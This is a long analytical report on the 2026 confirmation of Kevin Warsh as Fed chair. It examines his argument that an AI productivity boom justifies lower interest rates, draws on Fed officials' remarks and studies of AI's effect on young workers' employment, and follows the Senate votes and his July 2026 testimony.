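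The same calculation can include Warsh's side of the argument. Before the boom, with a neutral rate of 1 percent, inflation of 3 percent and no output gap, Taylor's rule gives a policy rate of 4.5 percent. Suppose AI adds one point a year to productivity growth, and firms pass on the whole saving in labor costs, which make up 60 percent of their total costs. Inflation falls to 2.4 percent and the rule gives 3.6 percent, about where the policy rate already was in April 2026. If the neutral rate also rises by one point, the rule gives 4.6 percent, slightly more than before the boom, because the higher neutral rate more than offsets the lower inflation.

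Four weeks before the hearing, Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed and a voting member of the FOMC in 2026, set out three scenarios along these lines in *Monetary Policy and Productivity* (Paulson, 2026). Her neutral rates include 2 percent inflation, and the last column shows them without it.

| Scenario | Long-run productivity growth | Neutral policy rate | After inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
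| Gains fade after the pandemic recovery | 1 to 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| AI brings a surge of three to five years | about 2.25% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| AI lifts growth for good | noticeably above 2.25% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

In April 2026 the policy rate was about 0.6 percent after inflation, which is close to neutral only in the scenario where AI disappoints. If Warsh is right that AI is the most productivity-enhancing wave of anyone's lifetime, the policy rate was almost a percentage point below neutral while he was arguing for lower rates. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, said in February that AI investment might be pushing the neutral rate up, according to Yardeni Research (2026).

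### Replies to the neutral-rate objection

The effect on interest rates depends largely on how long people expect the gains to last. If people expect AI to raise productivity for only a few years, Musalem explained, they save more of the extra income. That lowers the neutral rate, so the central bank can cut rates. He thought the recovery in productivity since the pandemic was less likely to be very persistent because it came largely from automation and investment in equipment. This reply allows for lower rates, but only by assuming that the boom is temporary.

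*Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026) contains an argument more favorable to Warsh. According to Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026), people are slow to notice a lasting change in growth, so at first they behave as if it were temporary. Costs fall while households save as before, and for a while the Fed gets lower inflation without a higher neutral rate. Greenspan's Fed may have been in that position in the mid-1990s, because the productivity boom was under way before the statistics recorded it.

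It is less clear that Williams's point applies to AI. Investors noticed AI quickly, and technology firms began spending vast sums before national productivity had moved. The typical household may still not be planning around higher future income. If so, the point holds for consumers but not for business investment.

The distribution of the gains matters too. If AI replaces workers and the income goes to shareholders, more of it ends up with the wealthy, who save a larger part of what they earn. Musalem cites research suggesting that this would push the neutral rate down. That defense of Warsh is hard to reconcile with the large increases in take-home pay he had promised. Warsh (2026) said in *In Our Time*, his August speech at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, that it was still unknown how much of the surplus would go to AI labs, chipmakers and other owners of scarce assets.

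The one-for-one rule is also only a convenient assumption. Paulson's first two scenarios differ by roughly one point in productivity growth but by only 0.6 points in the neutral rate. She notes that demographics and the global demand for savings also affect the neutral rate. With an effect of 0.6 points, the rule's rate in the earlier example is 4.2 percent, lower than before the boom but still higher than the actual rate.

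Some economists go further and argue that low interest rates would bring the boom forward by making research and new equipment cheaper to finance. Musalem replies that this takes "a lot of faith", both in the technology and in the Fed's influence over investment in it. His doubt seems reasonable about AI. A company that expects its revenue to multiply within a year is unlikely to cancel a data center because interest rates are a quarter of a percentage point higher, although smaller firms that borrow heavily might.

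Together, these replies mean that nobody can be sure a productivity boom requires higher rates. Awesome Capital's *Fed's Williams Says Unclear How Productivity Boom Impacts Rates* (2026) quotes Williams as saying the answer was "it depends". But Warsh had used the boom to argue for lower rates, which required its effects on costs to be clearly larger than its effects on borrowing and saving.

### What other Fed officials said

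Many of Warsh's future colleagues shared his optimism about AI. Musalem called himself "an AI and productivity optimist". Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed was "bullish" and saw "green shoots", but she told Axios that companies "haven't seen the productivity yet". Williams was confident that AI investment would support strong productivity growth in coming years, but he said in remarks published by the New York Fed (2026) that "right now, we're in a race between available supply and surging demand" and that higher costs had started to affect prices.

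They disagreed with Warsh about interest rates. Musalem thought it risky to rely on future productivity "to solve our inflation problem today". Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, described AI investment as a source of strong demand and said in July that the FOMC might need to raise rates soon if price pressures kept broadening. When Senator Jack Reed asked Warsh about his colleagues' views that month, Warsh called the disagreement "one of the good family fights".

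Officials became more definite about AI's effect on prices as the year went on. In May, Goolsbee said AI could raise or lower inflation. By October, officials were increasingly treating the investment boom as a lasting source of inflation (Almazora, *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote*, 2026). Levin quotes Paulson as saying that AI's effect on prices was clear, though its impact on productivity remained unclear. In November, Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson said AI investment was adding to demand and inflation pressure, while the timing and scale of the productivity gains were uncertain (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026).

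Paulson came closest to supporting Warsh on the general principle. She praised Greenspan's patience in the 1990s, and in March she saw no sign that the labor market was contributing to inflation. She said that if inflation had been at 2 percent, she would have felt more comfortable holding rates during a surge in growth to see whether it was inflationary. Even that is only an argument for not raising rates. Musalem notes that some members of Greenspan's committee worried about the neutral rate, including Governor Larry Meyer and Richmond Fed President Al Broaddus.

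Warsh's tone changed after he took office. At Jackson Hole he asked whether AI would cause a significant and sustained rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" Blunt Rochester had asked him nearly the same question in April. Warsh had set up a task force on productivity and jobs to help answer it, and he said its recommendations would not affect current rate decisions.

### Cutting too early and waiting too long

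The Fed can make two mistakes here, and each costs people something.

| | The boom comes | The boom doesn't come |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed cuts early | Demand keeps up with the extra supply, and unemployment stays low | Inflation rises from an already high level, and the Fed has to reverse course |
| The Fed waits | Inflation falls faster, but some people go without jobs until the Fed cuts | The Fed has avoided adding to inflation |

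Suppose AI raises potential output by 1 percent and the Fed doesn't notice for a year. If demand hasn't grown to match, output is 1 percent below potential. By the usual rule of thumb, unemployment is about half a percentage point higher than it needed to be, which means some 850,000 more people out of work. That is a serious loss, though the Fed can stop it from growing once it sees inflation falling.

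If the Fed acts on an extra 1 percent of potential output that doesn't exist, output goes 1 percent above potential and those 850,000 people have jobs for a time. But inflation rises, and to bring it down the Fed later has to hold output below potential, which puts people out of work.

A mistaken cut could also do damage that lasts longer than either swing in employment. Musalem, like Daryl Fairweather of Redfin, warns that long-term interest rates could rise if investors came to expect more inflation. Greenspan faced less of this risk because his predecessor, Paul Volcker, had already convinced the public that the Fed would stop inflation. In March 2026, Paulson thought long-term inflation expectations were still consistent with 2 percent but perhaps "a little more fragile". Two months later, Musalem said they were creeping higher.

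Musalem reported that economists at the St. Louis Fed put the probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth at 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026. At those odds, an early rate cut would be wrong three times as often as right, so it makes sense only if waiting through a real boom would do at least three times as much harm as cutting for a false one. That's hard to believe with inflation a percentage point above target and unemployment at 4.3 percent.

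Warsh could fairly object to the 25 percent estimate, because the economists based it on past productivity figures, which can't reveal a boom that has just begun, and AI has improved a great deal since early 2026. At 50 percent, the two harms would only have to be equal. The labor market was also weaker than the unemployment rate suggested. There was very little hiring and, as Warren pointed out in her written questions, many people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. Another year of waiting would be very hard on them, but their situation was a reason to consider a small cut whatever happened with AI.

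Musalem preferred to restrain demand first, then lower rates if the productivity gains came through and inflation eased. This approach gives up some output if the boom is real but protects against a false one. It also requires officials to recognize a real boom, and Paulson expected that it would take years, not months, to distinguish between her scenarios with confidence. Inflation figures come out every month, so in practice the Fed would probably have to judge by those, as Greenspan partly did.

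Blunt Rochester's first question was what happens to policy if the surge doesn't materialize. The answer depends on what AI companies do. If productivity disappoints but they keep building, demand stays high without the extra supply, and the Fed needs higher rates. If they run out of money and stop building, demand falls. Chips and computers get cheaper, as Levin expects, and lenders may take the losses that Warren described. The Fed might then cut rates to support a weak economy.

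## Scott and Moreno: what will AI do to jobs?

The Fed also has to aim for maximum employment, and AI could make that harder even if it lowers inflation. Two Republicans, Tim Scott and Bernie Moreno, raised this at the hearing, and Warsh brought it up in an answer to a third, Bill Hagerty.

### The exchanges about work

Before the first question, Scott told Warsh that AI would have a "massive impact" on the Fed's employment goal. "Our production may go up while our employment stays flat," he said, according to Rev, but he left the subject to his colleagues.

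His description already fit the economy fairly well. Productivity was growing while total employment had hardly changed. Unemployment had barely risen, but only because the labor force was flat too. If the labor force had grown by half a percent while employment stayed flat, about 850,000 more people would have been out of work.

Hagerty asked how Warsh's experience would shape the way he ran the Fed. Warsh replied that AI was reaching "something like escape velocity". He said it could make the Fed's job on inflation easier over time, but "there's a question about what that means for employment". Hagerty moved on to the Fed's involvement in climate and social policy.

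Falling inflation and rising unemployment are both textbook reasons to lower interest rates. Job losses from AI could therefore have strengthened Warsh's case for a cut, if cheaper borrowing can bring the jobs back, but he didn't make that argument.

Moreno, the last senator to speak, worried that some colleagues didn't think AI was "real" or underestimated how quickly it was moving. "It is happening insanely fast," he said. He asked Warsh whether AI could lead to "an employment shock, especially for entry level white collar jobs".

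Kennedy had worried that people were exaggerating what AI could do, while Moreno worried that senators were underestimating it. If Kennedy is right, AI will do little to lower inflation but will also destroy few jobs. Moreno's view implies that firms can produce more with fewer junior employees, which would support Warsh's argument about costs but hurt new graduates. Both senators could be right if managers overestimated AI and stopped hiring people whose work it couldn't yet do.

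The evidence on the speed of AI progress favors Moreno. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and closer to every three months since 2024.

Warsh agreed with Moreno about the pace and said he had changed his own views over the previous six to twelve months as the models improved. He was more confident that output would rise than about when the labor market would feel the effects. He said that delay had to be "central to the Fed's thinking", but he didn't say whether he expected a shock. He said he believed in what economists call the lump of labor fallacy, meaning he thought it was a mistake to assume there is a fixed amount of work. He also said some of the jobs people would have in two or three years were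 "unimaginable to us today".

### The lump of labor fallacy

The fallacy is to assume that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every job done by a machine leaves one fewer for people. Suppose ten bookkeepers look after 200 small businesses, 20 each, and charge each business $400 a month. With AI, each bookkeeper can look after 25. If the firm still has 200 clients, as the fallacy assumes, it needs only eight bookkeepers, and two lose their jobs.

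But competition may push the price down to $320. The 200 clients then save a total of $16,000 a month. If they spend it on repairs or advertising, it can pay for two workers elsewhere who each bring in $8,000 a month, the same as a bookkeeper. Or the lower price might attract 50 new clients, and the firm would still need all ten bookkeepers.

Moreno's next question came close to the fallacy Warsh had just described. He suggested that adding 10 to 30 million people to the country makes it harder to ensure everybody has a job. But immigrants also spend money, which creates work for others. Warsh said he would leave immigration policy to Congress.

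The example works because the firm passes on its savings and the clients spend them. If the firm's owner puts the $16,000 in the bank instead, nobody hires the two bookkeepers unless someone else borrows the money and spends it. Even if the new jobs appear, they may be in another city, require skills that a bookkeeper doesn't have, or pay much less, so a lot of people can end up worse off even when the economy has as many jobs as before.

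How long new jobs take to appear also matters, especially for the people Moreno asked about. If they take two or three years, someone who graduates at 22 will be 24 or 25 by then and may have missed the usual start to a career.

AI may also do much of the new work. In the third version of their study of AI and young workers, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen note that people kept their jobs and real wages rose through earlier waves of technology because human abilities are general. A bookkeeper who lost work to a spreadsheet could move to a task that the spreadsheet couldn't do. That is harder if the same AI system is improving at most kinds of office work at once.

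Warsh's point is a good answer to someone who predicts permanent mass unemployment just because machines can do more. But Moreno had asked about a shock to one group of workers, which can happen even if the total number of jobs recovers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence for Moreno's concern was already public before the hearing. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment had stayed stable. They published a new version in August 2026 with data through June.

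They used payroll records from ADP, which handles payroll for employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could affect, and divided them into five groups. Then they compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

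Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If exposed jobs had kept pace, an employer with 100 young workers in them in 2022 would have had 110 by June 2026. It had 89, which is 19 percent fewer. By the same measure the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. (The 16 percent in the earlier version came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm, so it doesn't belong in this series.)

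Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations after 2022, so a government figure for layoffs would miss most of what happened. Young workers already in those occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as did most other workers. Those young workers' base pay didn't fall noticeably.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task for them. It showed no similar decline in occupations where people mostly used Claude to help with a task, and employment of older workers in those occupations tended to rise. This is their best evidence that AI is responsible, because a general slump in office work would not obviously depend on how people use a chatbot.

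The economists also tested other explanations. The table shows the change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers only firms that were in the data from 2018 onward.

| Adjusted for | Ages 22 to 25 | Ages 35 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | +0.1 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −1.1 points |
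| Working from home | −15.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 points | +1.3 points |
| All three together | −8.0 points | +1.4 points |

When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of college-educated workers, the gap for young people halved, and with all three adjustments it was small enough to be due to chance. The data can't separate two possible explanations. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach.

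Another reason for caution is that exposed and less exposed jobs were already following different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the ADP sample includes too many large firms and too few restaurants and shops. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists say the results became more sensitive to their choice of method when they accounted for overall hiring at each firm. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

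Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be too small to show up clearly in national unemployment. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The missing jobs are therefore at most roughly 1 percent of all jobs in the sample, and some of the young people who didn't get them found other work. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent overall.

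Some predictions were far more dramatic. Frank and colleagues cite a May 2025 warning from Anthropic's chief executive that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. MeriTalk mentioned a congressional report estimating that 100 million jobs, nearly three fifths of the labor force, were at risk. By mid-2026, nothing close to that had happened. Moreno was right to single out entry-level jobs, but "shock" was too strong for a gap that had widened by four percentage points in about a year.

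### Did the trouble start before ChatGPT?

Frank and colleagues make the main challenge to the Stanford study, arguing in the October 2026 version of their paper that ChatGPT came too late to explain what happened. They estimated how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming unemployment benefits by combining monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 with employment in each occupation and state.

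That risk is normally much lower for office workers than for builders, for example. The difference narrowed sharply from early 2022 and vanished in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. But the risk for exposed workers began to rise months before ChatGPT's release and then leveled off. If AI had been the cause, the risk should have kept rising as more firms used AI.

Frank and colleagues think interest rates explain much of this. The Fed began raising the policy rate eight months before ChatGPT came out, and the narrowing followed the rate closely. AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release when they left interest rates out of their calculation, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they included interest rates.

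Many recent graduates can't claim unemployment insurance because they haven't worked long enough, so the team also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier classes to go into exposed jobs, and again the change began before ChatGPT. The team also found that graduates whose courses covered more material that AI can handle found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, and had higher starting pay if they went into highly exposed jobs.

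The two studies have different implications for the Fed. If high interest rates kept young people out of office jobs, lower rates should help them get in, but if AI kept them out, lower rates may not help much.

The timing of the latest data supports at least some role for AI. The Stanford gap kept growing even as the Fed cut the policy rate from 5.3 percent in 2024 to about 3.6 percent by April 2026. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also barely changed the gap. Frank and colleagues couldn't observe much of the later widening, because their LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024 and their data on unemployment claims end in October 2025. Their unemployment data also sort all workers into just 22 broad occupational groups, which could hide a decline in a few occupations.

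On the other hand, they make a strong case that something other than AI started the trouble. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and advertised far fewer programming jobs in 2022 and 2023. Some executives may also have blamed AI for layoffs they made to save money, a practice critics call "AI washing". Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably account for much of the early weakness, and AI for a growing part of what has happened since 2025, though it is still unclear how large a part.

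### Studies that find little effect

Most studies that look at all workers together find little change. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a large survey of Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official registers, so they could compare what people said about their use of ChatGPT with what their employers paid them. According to Frank and colleagues, a second round of the research found that nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that encouraged it, but their earnings hadn't measurably changed.

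American results are similar. Chandar, one of the three Stanford economists, found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in the government's monthly household survey, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Another survey, which Frank and colleagues cite, found slightly higher wages in occupations that used more AI and no drop in employment or job openings. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had also seen no effect on employment at their firms.

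These findings don't contradict the Stanford study, which also found no widespread job losses. Young workers are a small part of the workforce, and the household survey reaches too few of them in each occupation to give precise figures. A survey of employed people can also miss those that firms never hired.

Studies of particular firms and kinds of work more often find an effect. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a British study in which firms with many jobs exposed to AI also slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions.

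The same report covers freelancers. Clients pay them by the job and so can replace them quickly. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent. That fits Warsh's view that new work appears as old work goes away, although few translators can become machine learning programmers.

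An experiment cited by Frank and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that hype alone is stopping firms from hiring. Researchers showed randomly selected employers evidence of what AI could do. The employers raised their estimates of how much office work AI could automate, but they didn't change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training instead.

### What a rate cut can do for people who lose work to AI

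A rate cut works well when firms have laid people off for lack of customers, because their skills are still useful and firms want them back once spending recovers. It works less well for the two bookkeepers in the earlier example. Cheaper loans might lead people to build houses and eat out more, but that creates demand for electricians and cooks. If those workers are already scarce, wages and prices rise before the bookkeepers find work.

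If AI raises unemployment by one percentage point, about 1.7 million more people are out of work. By the usual rule of thumb, output is then about 2 percent below potential, and Taylor's rule lowers the policy rate by one point. But the rule of thumb applies only if firms would want these people back when they had more customers. If software now does their work, the economy may already be producing all it can without raising inflation. In that case the output gap is zero, and Taylor's rule does not lower the rate.

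Fed governor Lisa Cook made this argument two months before the hearing, in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026). She said that in an AI productivity boom, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". Slack means people and equipment that the economy could put to use without raising inflation. Cutting rates might then not reduce unemployment without also adding to inflation. She thought education and workforce policy might be better suited to addressing this unemployment.

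Kitco's *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* (2026) quotes Cook as saying that "job displacement may precede job creation", so unemployment could rise and some people could stop looking for work. She already saw signs of this among programmers and recent graduates, according to investingLive's *AI could trigger most significant reorganization of work in generations*, though overall unemployment was still 4.3 percent and layoffs were low.

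Cook agreed with Warsh that AI could raise productivity, but she expected it to force the Fed to choose between its two goals. In a written answer published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warsh told Warren that he didn't generally believe the goals worked "at cross purposes". If Cook is right, an AI boom could be an exception, and a rate cut to help displaced workers could make everyone's groceries more expensive.

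Her argument has limits. When workers are scarce, employers are more willing to train people and overlook missing qualifications, so strong demand can help a bookkeeper change careers. People who lose office jobs also compete for other work, which can slow wage growth and give the Fed more room to cut interest rates. If the gains from AI go to owners who save most of them, total spending may be too low. Rate cuts are the usual remedy for weak spending, whatever caused the layoffs.

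Job openings can help the Fed decide which problem it has. If AI has made people's skills obsolete while the rest of the economy is doing well, unemployment and job openings should both be high. In February 2026, job openings were falling, and Warren noted in a written question that the hiring rate was the lowest since 2011, apart from the pandemic. That looks more like weak demand for workers in general. She also quoted Christopher Waller, another Fed governor, who said in August 2025 that businesses had told him they were postponing hiring because of uncertainty about tariffs. On this evidence, AI was not the main reason for the weak job market in April 2026, and a modest rate cut might have helped some people find work.

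The unemployment rate alone won't show what AI is doing to jobs. Warsh told Tina Smith that the country was at full employment if Americans who wanted a job could find one. By that standard, a computer science graduate who ends up stacking shelves counts toward full employment, even though the Fed would want to know why she isn't programming.

### Written answers and a training bill

Senators asked for more detail in writing but learned very little. Mark Warner of Virginia, who was concerned about recent graduates, asked Warsh to name the biggest near-term risks from AI to entry-level employment. Warner acknowledged that the Fed doesn't set workforce policy, but thought workers and businesses could prepare if it spoke openly about the risks. Warsh replied with one sentence that didn't mention jobs.

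Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Warsh how he would update the Fed's models to capture AI's effect on the labor market, and whether he would use hiring data from companies or from the Labor Department. He said he looked forward to evaluating reforms with his colleagues. Warren challenged him with his own definition of full employment, asking whether low hiring and rising long-term unemployment meant that people who wanted a job increasingly couldn't find one. He answered this together with her question about the possibility that an AI boom never comes, and his reply mentioned neither hiring nor long-term unemployment.

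Raphael Warnock of Georgia ran out of time at the hearing just as he asked whether Warsh was worried about weak job growth. He later asked in writing what had caused the recent rise in unemployment and which groups of Americans Warsh was most concerned about. Warsh answered with two sentences about financial stability, nearly identical to those he gave Warren on the debts of data center companies. They were unrelated to Warnock's questions, so Warsh may have pasted them in by mistake.

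Cook's argument puts much of the responsibility on Congress, where Warnock had already introduced the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act in February 2026. The bill would increase funding for worker training. In July, his office's *Warnock Pushes Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh to Implement Artificial Intelligence Policy* mentioned the bill again but reported no progress. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, the bill lapses and Warnock would have to reintroduce it.

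Training might help, depending on the kind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young people in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while it rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice and mentorship. If AI is the reason, a young bookkeeper may gain less from another classroom course than from a paid job where she can learn from someone more experienced, but firms have been cutting back on those jobs.

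## The votes and the July 2026 hearing

### How the Tillis hold ended

Thom Tillis had refused to advance Warsh's nomination while the Justice Department was investigating Jerome Powell. On April 24, three days after the hearing, U.S. Attorney Jeanine Pirro said she was closing the investigation. By then a federal judge had twice thrown out subpoenas to Powell, finding that prosecutors wanted to pressure him to cut rates or resign, according to Axios' *DOJ drops criminal probe into Fed chair Jerome Powell* (2026). Pirro left the investigation of the Fed's renovation to its inspector general, whose office had been examining the project since the previous summer at Powell's request, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Pirro said she could resume her inquiry if the inspector general found evidence of wrongdoing.

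Tillis dropped his hold two days later. He said the Justice Department had assured him that the criminal case was "completely and fully settled", according to Bloomberg Law's *Warsh Confirmation Set to Advance as GOP Holdout Backs Vote* (2026). Elizabeth Warren disputed this in the Senate on May 13. She quoted Trump as saying that the investigation was "not dropped" and pointed out that the administration was still pursuing Lisa Cook.

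Powell wasn't reassured either, and said he would stay on the Fed's board as a governor because the Justice Department could reopen the case, according to Roll Call's *Warsh confirmed to lead Federal Reserve* (2026). His term as governor runs until 2028, and if he had left, Trump could have filled another seat. Warsh took the seat of Stephen Miran, the only FOMC member who had voted for a rate cut in March. So even if Warsh wanted lower rates as much as Miran did, his arrival added no votes for a cut.

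### The committee and Senate votes

The Senate had to vote on Warsh twice, because the chair must also be a member of the Fed's board.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 29 | Banking Committee sends the nomination to the full Senate | 13 | 11 |
| May 12 | Senate confirms Warsh to a 14-year term on the board | 51 | 45 |
| May 13 | Senate confirms Warsh as chair for four years | 54 | 45 |

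Bloomberg Law's *Fed Chair Pick Kevin Warsh Wins Key Senate Committee Vote* (2026) reported that the committee split along party lines. Warren said this had never happened with a Fed chair. Roll Call's *Warsh confirmed for Fed board, advanced for chairman post* (2026) gives the May 12 count. In the final vote, all 53 Republicans and one Democrat, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, supported Warsh. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York was absent.

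Treasury & Risk's *Senate confirms Warsh to lead Fed in narrowest ever vote* (2026) compares the result with Janet Yellen's 56 to 26 vote in 2014. Warsh got two fewer votes than Yellen, and 19 more senators voted against him.

Inflation had risen since the hearing. Figures published the day before the final vote showed consumer prices up 3.8 percent over the year to April, up from 3.3 percent in March. Fuel prices accounted for much of the increase, so the rise wasn't evidence for or against Warsh's AI argument, but it made an early rate cut harder to defend.

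### Did AI change anyone's vote?

Kennedy and Moreno voted for Warsh, and Van Hollen and Blunt Rochester voted against him, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record (2026). All four voted with their party, as they had in committee.

Van Hollen did not raise AI in his written questions, but he returned to it in a speech before the final vote. He said economists were "overwhelmingly skeptical" that AI could allow easier monetary policy without more inflation, especially in the near and medium term. His remark at the hearing had covered only a cut to 1 percent or lower by the end of 2026, so this broader claim suggests that he doubted the case for smaller cuts too. The Clark Center's poll supports his claim for the two years it covered.

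AI was a supporting point in Van Hollen's speech. He mainly complained that Warsh's views had moved "conveniently" toward the president's, and that Warsh wouldn't answer what Van Hollen called a basic economics question. He acknowledged that a change of mind did not automatically disqualify a nominee. If he had found the AI argument convincing, he would have had less reason to suspect that Warsh changed his mind to please Trump.

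Blunt Rochester named AI more directly, accusing Warsh of "blind confidence in the AI-driven productivity gains that are still highly uncertain" in *Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester Opposes Nomination of Kevin Warsh* (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2026). That's a fair criticism of his 2025 interviews, but not of what he said at the hearing, where he told her "we can't bank on" the gains.

AI probably didn't decide Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's vote. The day after the hearing, she told CNN that she had not supported Trump's nominees and that Warsh had given her no reason "to go against my precedent" (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, *Senator Blunt Rochester on CNN*, 2026).

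Neither Kennedy nor Moreno seems to have given AI as a reason for his vote. Moreno had not disagreed with Warsh about it. Kennedy had warned Warsh about hype from people selling stock, but he evidently didn't think a questionable forecast was enough to reject a nominee his party supported.

Other senators explained their votes without mentioning AI. Warren's speech was about Trump's influence, Warsh's undisclosed assets and his record in the 2008 crisis. Fetterman said in his office's *Fetterman Statement on Vote to Confirm Kevin Warsh as Federal Reserve Chair* (2026) that he believed Warsh would be transparent and that he valued Warsh's promise to keep the Fed independent. Senators from both parties had expressed doubts about the AI argument at the hearing, but only Fetterman crossed party lines in the final vote.

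### AI and prices at the July hearing

Warsh took office on May 22. The law requires the Fed chair to testify to Congress twice a year, and he first did so on July 14 in the House and July 15 before the Senate Banking Committee.

He told senators that AI companies were bidding up the price of chips. He expected AI to raise prices over the next year, but only once, because supply would respond. "Whether that's inflationary or not, that's up to the Federal Reserve," he added, according to Axios.

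Suppose that scarce chips and electricity add 0.3 points to inflation for one year. If inflation would otherwise be 3 percent, it rises to 3.3 percent and then returns to 3 percent, though prices stay 0.3 percent higher permanently. If workers ask for larger raises to make up the loss and firms charge more to cover those raises, inflation stays above 3 percent. The Fed can prevent this by holding interest rates higher than it otherwise would to limit demand. So the second reason is reassuring about inflation but is an argument against cutting rates.

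Warsh also treated AI's two effects on prices differently. In December 2025 he said AI could be "structurally disinflationary", but in July he described the price increases from it as a one-time change. Both claims can be right only if companies finish most of their building within a few years while other firms keep finding new uses for the technology.

Warsh admitted that he and his colleagues were largely guessing about when the productivity gains would come. Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island asked about the colleagues who disagreed with him. Warsh called this "one of the good family fights", acknowledging the disagreement without saying who was right. The answer may have been tactful, since he needed his colleagues' votes, but he did not tell Reed how he would weigh higher prices now against lower costs later.

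### Van Hollen's questions about Trump

Van Hollen asked whether Warsh had spoken with Trump since becoming chair. Warsh would not say. He said he didn't want to share discussions he had with the president, but he assured Van Hollen that Trump "has not tried to influence the conduct of monetary policy".

In the middle of that sentence, Warsh added "before I took this office, before I raised my right hand". Taken literally, his assurance covered only the months before he became chair, but Van Hollen had asked about the months since. Warsh may have been speaking loosely.

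Van Hollen had reason to want a precise answer. In April Warsh had testified that he had never told Trump where he thought interest rates should be. But Trump had told the Wall Street Journal after a 45-minute meeting in December that Warsh "thinks you have to lower interest rates". Eight Democrats on the committee, including Van Hollen, compared the two statements in a letter of April 28, published by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). They asked Warsh whether Trump was telling the truth and, if so, how Trump had learned Warsh's views.

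Three weeks after the July hearing, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had called Warsh repeatedly since his confirmation. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, told reporters that Trump and Warsh talked "all the time", according to Capitol Releases. On August 19 Van Hollen, Reed, Warren and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland wrote to Warsh again. In the letter (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, 2026), they said the conversations had apparently covered the economic effects of the Iran war and of AI.

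They asked him either to confirm in writing that he had had no contact with Trump since taking office or to add the calls to his public calendar. They also asked for a public account of any conversations. His calendars for May and June listed meetings with White House economic officials but no calls with the president. Powell's calendar for May 2019 listed a call with Trump from 4:42 to 4:47 p.m.

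The senators accepted that a Fed chair may occasionally talk to a president. What Trump and Warsh said about AI is unknown, and Trump may only have wanted to hear Warsh's views on it. But a forecast of an AI boom is hard to check and supports the lower rates Trump wants, so a chair who was giving in to pressure could easily use it as a justification. If Warsh had disclosed the calls, it would have been easier to believe that his views on AI were his own.

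### Warnock on AI spending and retirement savings

Raphael Warnock of Georgia asked what would happen to the economy if the boom failed and AI companies never made a profit. He cited a Bloomberg analysis that put AI spending at about 8 percent of U.S. gross domestic product, but said none of the major AI models had been "meaningfully profitable".

According to the transcript from Senator Warnock's office, Warsh answered, "I think the capital markets would dry up for them," and said they would cut back on some of their investment.

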